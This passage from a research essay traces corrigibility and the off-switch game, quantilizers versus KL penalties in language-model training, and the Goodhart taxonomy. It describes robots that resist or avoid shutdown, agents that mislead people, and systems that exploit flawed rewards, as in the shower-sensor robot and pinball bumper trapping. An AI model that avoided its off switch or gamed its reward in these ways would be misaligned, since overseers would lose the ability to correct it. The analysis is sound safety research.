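Here $E[\dot{\pi}^H]$ is how much more likely the human becomes to allow the action as the action's value rises, averaged over the values the robot thinks possible. $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. A more uncertain robot has more reason to defer, while a confident robot with an unreliable human has reason to bypass her. Bypassing her is sometimes the right choice. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an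 off switch.

Designers can't make a robot safe just by making it as uncertain as possible, because it would no longer know which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Making it more uncertain than that strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

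### Same problem, different assumptions

In the 2015 model, the agent has nothing more to learn about its utility function, so it has no reason to care why someone pressed the button. In the off-switch game, the press is evidence that the robot's proposed action was bad. The 2015 paper therefore had to balance the agent's incentives by design, while the Berkeley group could derive them from the robot's uncertainty.

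If a coin toss, instead of the human, decides whether the robot in the example may act, deferring is worth 1, halfway between acting and switching off. Deferring can never be worth more than the better of those two options when the human's choices are unrelated to the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the indifference results in the 2015 paper.

The game avoids the 2015 problem more than it solves it. It doesn't include successors, and the robot's incentive to defer disappears as the robot becomes certain of what the person wants. Filan suggested that a robot would eventually learn everything it could from a person's behavior and end up in the situation that Soares and colleagues had described. Hadfield-Menell replied that the person's preferences might change, which would give the robot more to learn. He added that a robot that had truly removed its uncertainty,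 using a correct method, wouldn't need an off switch.

It is hard to know that the method is correct, and Soares and colleagues had already considered uncertainty about utility in 2015 and rejected it for this reason. Suppose that programmers build an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent doesn't know what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them. Its uncertainty doesn't help because the programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal, and the agent is uncertain only about how to achieve it.

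### Carey's objection and the reply

Carey (2017) turned this worry into a formal objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the Berkeley group's more general model of a robot that infers a person's goal from her behavior. Carey's work came from the agent foundations side of the debate, since MIRI funded it and Soares commented on drafts.

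In Carey's first game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which it is and recommends an action. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make the robot count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever she recommends. The error and the bad outcome occur together 5% of the time, which contributes an average loss of 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average however well she plays.

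Adding an off switch that the robot is free to ignore makes no difference. With the sign error, the robot rates the risky action above the safe one in either case, so nothing the human does can change its choice. The robot doesn't draw the right conclusions from the human's behavior, which violates an assumption of the theorem about deferring.

Carey then supposed that the programmers had hard-coded the robot to obey the switch. The human can recommend the safe action and switch the robot off if it takes the risky one, which gives her 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that can avoid the states where the switch works will do so. A simple form of utility indifference prevents this only if avoiding those states leaves the robot worse off. If the robot gains even slightly from avoiding them, perhaps by using parts of the switch for another purpose, it will still do so.

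Carey concluded that an off switch should work even if the rest of the system has serious errors, because people need it most when everything else has failed. He recommended a small shutdown module, with code simple enough to verify, that could override the rest of the system. The system would also need to have no incentive to remove the module. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the Berkeley framework, so he was objecting to the theorem's assumptions, not the whole approach.

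Part of the Berkeley group's answer came before Carey's paper. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell studied a repeated version of the game, in which a person orders one of ten actions in each round and the robot decides whether to obey. As Hadfield-Menell told Filan, a robot that weighs each order against its own estimate does better than one that always obeys, if its model includes everything the person cares about. If the model leaves out enough of what the person cares about, the robot can become confidently wrong and may even disobey in the first round. Irrelevant features in the model do much less harm, because the robot eventually learns to ignore them.

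Hadfield-Menell thinks a robot should weigh whether to obey orders only where its designers have done a good job of identifying what matters, which may be true of self-driving cars. Elsewhere, it should just obey for a long initial period.

Milli and colleagues also suggested a way to detect a bad model. The robot obeys for a set number of rounds, then starts using its own judgment only if its model has predicted the person's orders well. Carey found that this test can miss a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and treats them as the same. Each time the person orders the good action, the robot's prediction seems to be right, so it passes the test. It then keeps choosing the bad action, so if the good action was to shut down, it never does.

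The Berkeley reply gives designers useful advice about when to trust a robot's judgment, but it concedes Carey's main point. Designers can follow the advice only if they know how good their model is, and they most need an off switch when they are wrong about that.

### How the problem reached Berkeley

The off-switch game was not an independent discovery of the shutdown problem. In their review of related work, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the 2015 corrigibility paper as a first step toward formalizing Omohundro's arguments. Hadfield-Menell was more direct in his interview with Filan, where he said the group was "inspired by Soares et al's paper on corrigibility" and wanted to translate some of its ideas into their own framework. He said the off-switch paper also grew out of Russell's conversations with AI researchers about the dangers of advanced AI, in which people often replied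 that they could just turn a system off. Researchers have little reason to exaggerate what they owe to others, so this acknowledgment is probably reliable.

An earlier talk supports his account. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* lists a talk by Hadfield-Menell on June 8, 2016, about designing "corrigible, yet functional" agents. MIRI held the colloquium at its Berkeley offices with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked. The institute reported that the talk and Russell's work on CIRL had "inspired lots of interest and discussion".

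Near the beginning of the slides for his talk, *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell quotes MIRI's four-part definition of corrigibility. He also lists utility indifference among the possible solutions, but objects that it can't give a robot an incentive to preserve people's ability to shut it down. The rest of the slides present the game and three theorems much like those in the paper. The academic version was therefore public five months before the paper, and only about twenty months after *Corrigibility*.

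The method, by contrast, came from the Berkeley group's own work on CIRL, which addresses the broader question of how a robot can help a person whose goals it has to learn. Agent foundations researchers had thought of making an agent uncertain about its utility function, but they dismissed the idea before finding out what it could do under favorable assumptions, so the Berkeley group deserves the credit for the theorem.

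*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, addresses a related problem, but it is little evidence of what people outside the program would have done alone, because Armstrong also co-wrote *Corrigibility*. The paper is about whether interruptions teach a learning agent the wrong lesson. If people stop a robot whenever it goes near the stairs, it may learn that stairs are unrewarding, or learn to avoid the people. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the paper, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a forced change to the agent's policy. They show that some learning methods still find the policy they would have found without interruptions, as long as the interruptions aren't too frequent. These methods are "off-policy", meaning that they can learn about one way of behaving while following another.

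University teachers have since presented the two lines of work together. Nalisnick's University of Amsterdam lecture, *The Off-Switch Problem*, covers corrigibility and the off-switch game under one heading. A University of Cambridge seminar announcement, *'Off-Switch Games' and Corrigibility*, also pairs the two papers and mentions disagreement over whether inferring a person's goals can always guarantee corrigibility. The lecture and the announcement both treat the papers as separate approaches to one problem, which is more accurate than calling them the same idea.

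### Nayebi's proofs

More recent research combines the two approaches. *Human Control* (2023), which Carey later wrote with Tom Everitt, gives conditions under which an off switch protects people. The system has to obey a shutdown command, the human has to give the command whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an immediate shutdown must do no harm on average. At Berkeley, Garber, Russell and colleagues (2025) extended the off-switch game to cases where the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. They found that giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait for her decision.

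Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), uses this extended game to test the five requirements from the 2015 paper. He first proves that no single reward function can meet them all in every environment that has an off switch, a way for the agent to replace its own rewards with higher ones, and catastrophes that the reward function scores as good outcomes.

Nayebi's solution is to give the agent five separate scores, for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. He weights them so that doing the task better can't make up for a loss of safety. In a single round, the agent's best policy is to wait for approval, and the agent then meets every requirement except the one about successors, which can't apply in one round. For longer games, he stipulates that any successor the agent creates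 must inherit the same scores. He also puts an upper bound on the probability of a violation when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly.

Nayebi calls his result the "first complete formal solution" to corrigibility in the off-switch game. The proofs are a real advance, but they solve a different problem from the one in the earlier papers. His agent defers because deferring earns it the most important score, whereas the robot in the earlier Berkeley work had a reason to defer without being rewarded for it.

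The old objection to penalties may also apply to Nayebi's agent. If misleading people would help the agent with its task, it has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that his definitions miss. The score for telling the truth covers only false statements, so Nayebi relies on the score for irreversible effects to prevent the agent from using true statements to mislead people into doing something they can't undo.

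He acknowledges other limits. An agent can be corrigible and still do harm on average, so the human has to stop it at the right moments. If an attacker has changed the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever violate the requirements, although people can check its behavior over a limited number of steps. The design is also not ready to use in current language models. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that collects arguments from MIRI's side of the debate, still includes the claim that intelligence usually implies incorrigibility.

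### How much later each part would have come

The Berkeley talk gives a rough lower limit on how long academics would have taken to state the problem without MIRI. They took about twenty months to present their own model with MIRI's paper to work from, and they would probably not have been faster without it. The main exception is Armstrong, if he counts as an outsider. He was at Oxford, already had part of the mathematics in 2010, and might have stated the problem sooner.

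An upper limit is harder to set. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, from MIRI, points out that AI researchers usually took an agent's utility function as given, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say much the same. Researchers who do this are unlikely to ask how an agent could let others correct its goals. According to Hadfield-Menell, few AI researchers knew much about AI safety in 2015. But awareness grew over the following years, and Russell already had a reason to answer people who said they could just turn a system off. A formal version of the shutdown problem would probably have appeared anyway, two to five years later.

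The full list of requirements might have taken longer, perhaps five to ten years, though this is little better than a guess. The requirement about successors is the least likely to have come from the Berkeley group, whose game did not model successors. Nayebi took it from MIRI's list more than a decade after the list became public.

Not having the word "corrigibility" would hardly have delayed the research. Robert Miles suggested "corrigible" in May 2014, in a discussion on Yudkowsky's Facebook page, and Orseau and Armstrong used "interruptible" instead. But "corrigibility" covers more than shutdown, so a narrower name might have drawn less attention to other kinds of correction.

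Without the 2015 paper, the theorem about deferring would have come at most about two years later, and possibly no later at all. The Berkeley group had already developed CIRL, the mathematics was close to a standard result, and Hadfield-Menell said that the underlying point about incentives was "not that hard to show with math". The group might have lacked a reason to apply its model to an off switch so soon. Russell's debates could have provided one, but if the program had prompted his interest in AI risk, both the problem and the theorem could have come much later.

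## Quantilizers and KL regularization

Corrigibility lets people correct an agent after they have given it the wrong goal. A quantilizer makes the wrong goal less harmful, because the agent can't stray far from behavior that people already trust. Engineers now use KL regularization to keep language models near their earlier behavior during training, but it lacks Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers about harms that nobody has measured.

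### Taylor's guarantee

A quantilizer uses a trusted distribution *D* over actions and a proxy score *U*. It ranks actions by *U*, keeps the top-scoring ones that together make up a fraction *q* of *D*'s probability, and picks among them in proportion to their probability under *D*. If *q* is 1, it samples from *D* itself. As *q* shrinks toward 0, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action with nonzero probability under *D*.

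MIRI presented quantilization as a way to formalize satisficing, which means settling for an action that is good enough. An ordinary satisficer might build a maximizer to do the task, since that is often good enough. A quantilizer rarely does this if such actions are rare in the trusted distribution.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof of Taylor's guarantee. When the quantilizer throws away all but a fraction *q* of the distribution, it scales up what is left by 1/*q*. An action that survives is therefore at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the others have probability zero. Writing *Q* for the quantilizer's distribution,

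$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Now let *C*(*a*) be any cost that the proxy score leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Then

$$E_Q[C] = \sum_a Q(a)\,C(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,C(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_D[C].$$

This is Taylor's tenfold limit when *q* = 0.1, and a hundredfold limit when *q* = 0.01. The designers only need to believe that the trusted distribution is fairly harmless, even if they don't know what *C* is or have never thought of it.

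Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best strategy for designers who know only that the expected cost under the trusted distribution is at most *k*. All of the cost might be on the action whose probability a rival strategy raises by the largest factor, *t*, and the rival's expected cost would then be *tk*. So designers who want to guarantee an expected cost of no more than *k*/*q* can't let the strategy raise any action's probability by a factor of more than 1/*q*. Within that limit, they get the highest expected score by raising the probabilities of the best-scoring actions by the full factor until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. If a strategy ever takes an action that the trusted distribution never takes, its expected cost has no guaranteed limit.

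### What the guarantee assumes

The proof breaks down if the hidden part of an action's value can be positive. Carey extended it to cases where hidden benefits are at most some number *c*. The quantilizer's hidden loss is then at most

$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

With *k* = 1, *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.1, the loss could be as high as 19 instead of 10, because hidden benefits in the trusted distribution may have offset larger hidden harms. If both benefits and harms are unbounded, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If harms are bounded but benefits aren't, either imitating or maximizing has a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between.

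These conditions rule out many ambitious uses. One condition is that doing somewhat better than a human has to be enough. If a human would find a cure for a disease once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that usually finds the cure needs a *q* of about one in a million, and its guarantee then allows a million times the ordinary harm. *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, argues that an agent with a fully general task could have enormous hidden effects, good or bad, so only imitation would be safe. The post still calls quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety, and leaves open whether any important task meets Taylor's conditions.

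Repeated decisions are another difficulty, which MIRI acknowledged when it announced the paper. A 10% quantilizer that makes ten decisions can make a particular sequence of actions 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the harm comes from the whole sequence, as when ten harmless purchases add up to a bomb, the tenfold bound no longer holds. The designers can restore it by quantilizing over complete plans, and for a finite Markov decision process (a standard model of step-by-step decisions), a computer can find the best such policy in polynomial time. But they then need a base distribution over whole plans that they can trust, which is harder to get than one over single actions.

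The trusted distribution must also stay trustworthy. The discussion under the LessWrong post gives the example of a school that hires a teacher at random from those whose students score above some threshold. This works if only a limited number of teachers have inflated their students' scores, but if every teacher is already teaching to the test as hard as possible, the scores can be arbitrarily misleading.

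### The KL penalty

Instead of limiting how much more likely each action can become, KL regularization charges for the overall difference from the trusted distribution, or reference policy. The agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

$$E_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, D), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, D) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{D(a)}.$$

The number β sets the price of moving away. The best policy has a simple form, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in a few lines. Multiply each action's trusted probability by exp(*U*/β), then divide by the total, *Z*, so that the probabilities sum to 1:

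$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, D(a)\, e^{U(a)/\beta}.$$

The objective equals β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

A quantilizer uses the scores only to rank actions, so an action with a score of 20 gets the same boost as one with a score of 2 if both are in the top fraction. Under the KL penalty, the boost grows exponentially with the score.

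### A thousand actions

Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions, all equally likely under the trusted distribution. One is an exploit, with a proxy score of 20 and a harm of 1,000 that the score doesn't include. Of the 999 harmless actions, 99 are good, with a score of 2, and 900 are ordinary, with a score of 1.

| Policy | Chance of exploit | Chance of a good action | Average proxy score | Expected harm |
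|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted distribution | 0.1% | 9.9% | 1.12 | 1 |
| 10% quantilizer | 1% | 99% | 2.18 | 10 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 20.0 | about 1,000 |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 4.2% | 11.3% | 1.91 | 42 |
| KL penalty, β = 10 | 0.7% | 10.8% | 1.23 | 6.6 |

The quantilizer picks from the top 100 actions, which are the exploit and the 99 good ones. Expected harm rises from 1 to 10, the maximum Taylor's theorem allows. With β = 1, the KL-regularized agent almost always takes the exploit, because the exploit raises the score by almost 19, while the penalty for always taking an action that originally had a one in a thousand chance is only log 1,000, or about 6.9.

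A higher β makes the agent safer, and at β = 10 it does less harm than the quantilizer. But at that setting it is nearly useless, since it takes a good action only 10.8% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the trusted distribution. No value of β avoids this problem, because any penalty light enough to favor the good actions favors the exploit far more. A quantilizer with *q* set to allow the same expected harm as the β = 10 agent (6.6) would take a good action about 65% of the time.

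The right β also depends on how wrong the scores are. If the exploit's score were 200 instead of 20, the agent with β = 10 would take it more than 99.99% of the time, while the quantilizer would still take it 1% of the time. Both methods keep the agent near a trusted policy, but only the quantilizer limits harm whatever the scores are.

Designers can give the KL penalty a similar limit by capping the scores. Then no action's probability can rise by a factor of more than exp(*R*/β), where *R* is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. With scores capped at 3 and β = 1, the agent in the example takes the exploit 0.6% of the time and a good action 23% of the time. This is much better than any uncapped setting in the table, but it works only because the cap is sensible.

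### Large errors and other penalties

Replacing the penalty weighted by β with a fixed limit on the KL divergence can still allow large expected harm. The 10% quantilizer in the example has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, from the trusted distribution. Another policy with the same divergence could take the exploit about 43% of the time, for an expected harm of 430. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each action has become, so a huge increase in the probability of one rare action can produce only a small divergence.

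The problem is worst when the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls slowly as its size grows. Suppose that under the trusted distribution, the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*², so an error of more than a million has a one in a trillion chance. Consider an agent that follows the trusted distribution 99.9% of the time and otherwise takes one of these overrated actions. Its average score is at least about a thousand higher, yet its KL divergence is only about 0.02. By choosing actions with even larger errors, less often, it can raise the score without limit while the divergence keeps shrinking, and it may do no real good. The formula for the best policy stops working because *Z* is infinite. If errors instead follow a normal distribution, large ones are so rare that reaching them adds more to the KL penalty than to the score.

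A quantilizer in the same situation might not do much good either, because errors could have put many of the actions in its top tenth. But its expected harm would still be at most ten times that of the trusted distribution.

Some penalties fall between KL and the quantilizer's limit, which is the extreme case because it depends only on the largest increase in any action's probability. The chi-squared divergence averages the increase itself instead of its logarithm, so it is more sensitive than KL to a large increase in a rare action. A policy with the same chi-squared divergence as the 10% quantilizer could take the exploit at most 9.6% of the time, compared with 43% under KL and 1% under the quantilizer's own limit.

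### Best-of-*n* sampling

Best-of-*n* sampling is a much simpler method with almost the same guarantee. An engineer has a model produce *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if the model produces it at least once, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its original probability. So best-of-*n* can do at most *n* times the expected harm of the original model, just like a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*.

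In the example, the best of ten actions is the exploit just under 1% of the time, so the expected harm is again about 10. The average score is 1.83, lower than the quantilizer's 2.18, because all ten actions are ordinary 35% of the time. Taylor's theorem implies that every method except quantilization has some loss of this kind. But best-of-*n* doesn't require knowing the whole distribution, and anyone with a scoring program might think of it without worrying about worst cases.

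### How the KL penalty reached language models

Relative entropy policy search, a robotics method from 2010, used the same divergence that Todorov and Kappen had used. It limited the divergence between one round of learning and the next so that a robot wouldn't lose what it had already learned.

Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied the penalty to sequence models, which generate music or text one piece at a time. They worried that training a model to earn rewards would make it lose what it had learned from its data. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), they therefore use a model already trained on data as the reference policy, and train a new one to earn rewards while staying close to it. They call this a KL control problem and cite Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik for the method.

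Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2, an early large language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They had people choose the best of four continuations of a text, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and then trained GPT-2 to score well with the reward model. They took the KL penalty from Jaques and colleagues, and they don't mention quantilizers in their introduction or their description of the method.

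They give three reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model's output varied, keeps the text coherent and on topic, and stops the model from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. The third reason is very close to Taylor's. A reward model trained on ordinary text may give a high score to strange text that no person has judged, just as a utility function may give a high score to an action its designers never considered. So by 2019 machine learning researchers were using a trusted distribution to protect against mistaken scores, although they had not proved how much protection it gave.

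The drift Ziegler and colleagues allowed shows how different the two kinds of protection are. In some runs, they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence, which was 8 in one experiment. A policy with that much divergence could always produce a kind of text that the original model produced about once in 3,000 tries. A quantilizer with the same divergence could too, but it would need a *q* of about one in 3,000, and its designers would know they were accepting up to about 3,000 times the original harm.

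The penalty also can't prevent bad behavior that is already common. When summarizing articles, the trained models mostly copied whole sentences. Human judges preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, possibly because they relied on simple rules of thumb, such as checking for copied text to judge accuracy. Quantilizers would have the same weakness, since copying isn't unusual for a language model.

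Later researchers gave the penalty other justifications. Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argued in a 2022 paper, included in Korbak's *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), that this kind of training is "better viewed as Bayesian inference". The reference policy is like a prior belief, exp(*U*/β) is like new evidence, and the best policy is the updated belief. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the single highest-scoring text, which is a poor result for a system meant to write many different things. This is a good reason for having a penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty limits harm when the score is wrong, because a Bayesian update on wrong evidence can be confidently wrong too.

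### Older versions of Taylor's mathematics

Sampling from the top fraction of a distribution was also an old technique. The cross-entropy method, which searches for good solutions to a control problem, repeatedly draws a sample of candidates, keeps a percentage with the highest scores, and fits a new distribution to those. If the scores are accurate, a single round is almost the same as quantilizing. But the method searches for the best solution, so it runs for many rounds, and ten rounds of keeping the top tenth can make a candidate ten billion times as likely as it was at the start.

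In this line of work, Goschin, Weinstein and Littman came closest to Taylor's question with *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (2013). They pointed out that keeping the top percentage can favor the wrong solutions when scores are noisy. If half of the candidates always score 5, and the other half score 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, the top tenth will come entirely from the second group, even though its average score is only 2. They considered this a flaw and offered a version of the method that maximizes the average. They wanted to optimize the score more accurately, whereas Taylor thought that optimizing it too well was dangerous.

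Finance had an even closer match in conditional value-at-risk, which became a standard measure around 2000. It is the average result in the worst *q* of cases, such as the average loss on the worst 5% of days. A quantilizer's average score is the same calculation for the best *q* of cases. Researchers in finance also knew that conditional value-at-risk equals the worst average that can result from reweighting the probabilities, if no outcome may become more than 1/*q* times as likely. With "best" in place of "worst", this is the part of Taylor's optimality theorem that shows how to get the highest score within the limit.

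The mathematics was available fifteen years before Taylor's paper. In finance, the reweighting represented doubt about whether the probabilities were right. Taylor treated it as the agent's choice and asked how it would affect a second quantity that nobody could measure. The answer takes one line of algebra, but there is little sign that anyone had asked the question before.

### Corrupted rewards and three games

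The main academic use of quantilizers was in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied agents whose observed rewards can differ from the true ones. One of its examples is a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

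They first proved that no agent can do well without assuming something about the errors in its reward. The robot might suspect that the reward for showering is false, but for all it knows, the reward for baking cakes is false and showering is what people want. In the worst case, every policy falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst policy does. Even when the errors are limited, an agent that uses Bayesian reasoning to correct for them can still do almost as badly as possible.

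Randomness helps if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Suppose that a robot can be in any of 10,000 states, with true rewards between 0 and 1. At least 1,000 of them are worth 0.9 or more, and another 100 are worthless but appear to be worth 1. A robot that goes to the state with the highest observed reward may well end up in a worthless one and stay there. A robot that picks at random among all the states that appear to be worth at least 0.9 has at least a 10 in 11 chance of finding a good one, so its expected reward is at least 0.81. Everitt and colleagues cite Taylor for this approach. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, which they say is rarely true outside toy problems.

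Carey tested quantilizers against human demonstrations in three computer games, with a misleading proxy in each. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the best-scoring demonstrations.

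Agents trained to maximize the proxy did so in all three games but performed badly at the real task, so the quantilizers beat them easily. In Hopper, the 1% quantilizer also did much better than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitating agent. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous.

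Taylor's guarantee applied only in pinball, because the hidden part of that game's score could never be positive. These results are consistent with the theorem, which limits harm but doesn't guarantee that a quantilizer will beat imitation. They do show a practical drawback of quantilizing. Carey had 380 recorded games of pinball, so a 1% quantilizer would have only about four to learn from.

### What engineers use now

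According to Lambert, most systems that train language models on human feedback still used a KL penalty in 2026. He describes it mainly as protection against over-optimization, in which a model raises its score by producing nonsense, repeating itself or switching languages. Researchers have tried many other restraints, but most disappear by the next version of the model.

Some recipes for training reasoning models leave out the KL penalty. A program can often check whether the answer to a mathematical problem is right, so the model is less likely to exploit a flawed reward model, and engineers want the model to move far from where it started. Dropping the penalty may also change less than it seems to. Lambert describes research by Shenfeld and colleagues in which reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the original model even without the penalty. In their experiments, the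 KL divergence from the original model was a very good predictor of how much a model had forgotten.

Hardly anyone trains quantilizers. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, someone who co-wrote a proposal for risk-averse AI called training one an open problem. An engineer can get quantilizer-like behavior from a finished model by sampling many answers and choosing one at random from the top-scoring tenth. This takes about as much compute as best-of-*n*, which is simpler and gives nearly the same protection. Training the model itself to behave this way is harder, because repeatedly training on the best answers brings back the compounding problem of the cross-entropy method.

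### Was the theorem the contribution?

Agent foundations deserves little credit for the idea of staying near a trusted policy. The method passed from Todorov's work to modern language models through Jaques and Ziegler, who both explained where they got it. A defender of Taylor's work can accept this and say that its contribution was the optimality theorem. If the designers trust a policy and know nothing about the hidden costs except that they can't be negative, then quantilization is the best they can do. The older work on KL control does not contain this result.

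The defense is largely right, but it doesn't make the theorem as distinctive as it sounds. Other methods are optimal for other goals. For example, the KL-regularized policy gets the highest score for a given KL divergence. Taylor's criterion is special because it corresponds to a limit on unknown harm, which designers of a powerful system would want to know about. For that purpose, the 1/*q* bound is probably more useful than the optimality result. An engineer who uses best-of-*n* can use the bound to judge how much extra risk to expect, even if the method isn't optimal.

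Advocates of quantilization have sometimes overstated the case against its rivals. *when to use quantilization* argues that agents which maximize a mixture of score and similarity to the trusted distribution can do unlimited harm, because they tend to settle on a single action. This is true of the post's formula, which adds a bonus for likely actions, but not in the same way of a full KL penalty, which spreads the agent's choices over many actions. The example of the thousand actions is a fairer objection, since the KL-regularized agent still chooses at random but can take the exploit almost every time.

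### How much later each part would have come

Researchers would have started using KL regularization for language models when they did even without Taylor's work on quantilizers. They had the method from control theory and their own reasons to use it.

Without agent foundations, sampling from the top fraction would have come at most about two years later as a way for an agent to choose its actions. Carey reports that Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch independently rediscovered it in 2017 while working on planning with a learned model of the world. They scored actions by the performance that the model predicted, which can be wrong like any other proxy. This is the best evidence in the whole case, but the rediscovery may not have been fully independent, because Abbeel had also written a paper with Hadfield-Menell and Russell about badly specified rewards and could have heard of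 quantilizers.

The guarantee would have taken longer. Mishra and colleagues used the method without analyzing in much detail why it worked, and Ziegler and colleagues worried about the limits of their reward model without proving anything about them. Both groups could easily have done the algebra, but they had no reason to ask how bad the worst case could be under a cost function that nobody had specified. Everitt and colleagues were asking a similar question by 2017, but they had read Taylor, so their paper can't show when they would have found the answer on their own. They or similar researchers might have proved the bound within two or three years. Otherwise, the proof would probably not have come until the early 2020s, when many more people were training models against flawed reward models and using best-of-*n*. A reasonable estimate of the delay is two to seven years for the 1/*q* bound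 and perhaps three to ten for the optimality theorem, which requires asking a more specific question.

Few people would have noticed the delay. Control theorists had little reason to come across Taylor's paper, which AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* page lists among eleven from the workshop, including one on teaching ethics with the story "The Machine Stops". The work that clearly depended on her paper is mainly one part of the study by Everitt and colleagues, Carey's experiments, and some extensions by people close to the program. Those years will have mattered more if engineers start choosing *n* or *q* based on how much extra harm they can accept.

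## The Goodhart taxonomy and lists of specification gaming

A quantilizer guards against a proxy that is reliable for ordinary actions but badly wrong about extreme ones. Garrabrant's December 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes this failure from three others and suggests remedies for each. Meanwhile, AI researchers were collecting cases of systems exploiting their proxies. The agent foundations program therefore deserves little credit for noticing the problem, and its case for credit rests on sorting the failures by cause.

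### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Garrabrant illustrates all four kinds of Goodhart effect with basketball. Height is the proxy for skill, except in the causal example, where skill is the proxy for height.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also selects for errors that raised the score | The best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse | Find a more accurate proxy, and expect less than the score promises |
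| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme scores | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk | Settle for a high score instead of the highest |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does nothing for the goal | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball | Check that the proxy causes the goal before trying to raise it |
| Adversarial | Others with their own aims game the proxy | Aspiring professionals lie about their height | Keep the proxy secret, if the adversary isn't too clever |

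*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives simple models of these failures and divides most of them further. An extremal failure can happen because people fitted too simple a rule to too little data, or because the relationship itself changes. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than high in the atmosphere, so a rule that is correct at low altitude fails higher up.

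A causal failure can happen even when a model describes the current situation accurately. A planner may use an excellent model of the wind to place windmills, but if he builds enough of them, they change the wind and the model no longer applies. Choosing among existing things can't cause this kind of failure, because choosing doesn't change them. For example, a coach can cause it by buying his players thick-soled shoes, but not by recruiting tall players.

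A failure can be causal or adversarial depending on whose proxy it is. Suppose a teacher changes his students' grades. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as a causal failure if he was using the grades to measure learning, and as an adversarial one if the school was using them to judge him.

### Why high scores disappoint

The regressional kind is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that an option's score *U* is its true value *V* plus an error *X*. The value and the error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. For an option that scores *x*, the expected value and the expected error must add up to the score:

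$$E[V \mid U = x] + E[X \mid U = x] = x.$$

Nothing in this setup distinguishes *V* from *X*, so the two terms are equal, and

$$E[V \mid U = x] = \frac{x}{2}.$$

An option that scores 4 is therefore worth 2 on average. If the variances differ, the expected value is

$$E[V \mid U = x] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, x,$$

so when the errors have three times the variance of the true values, an option is worth only a quarter of its score.

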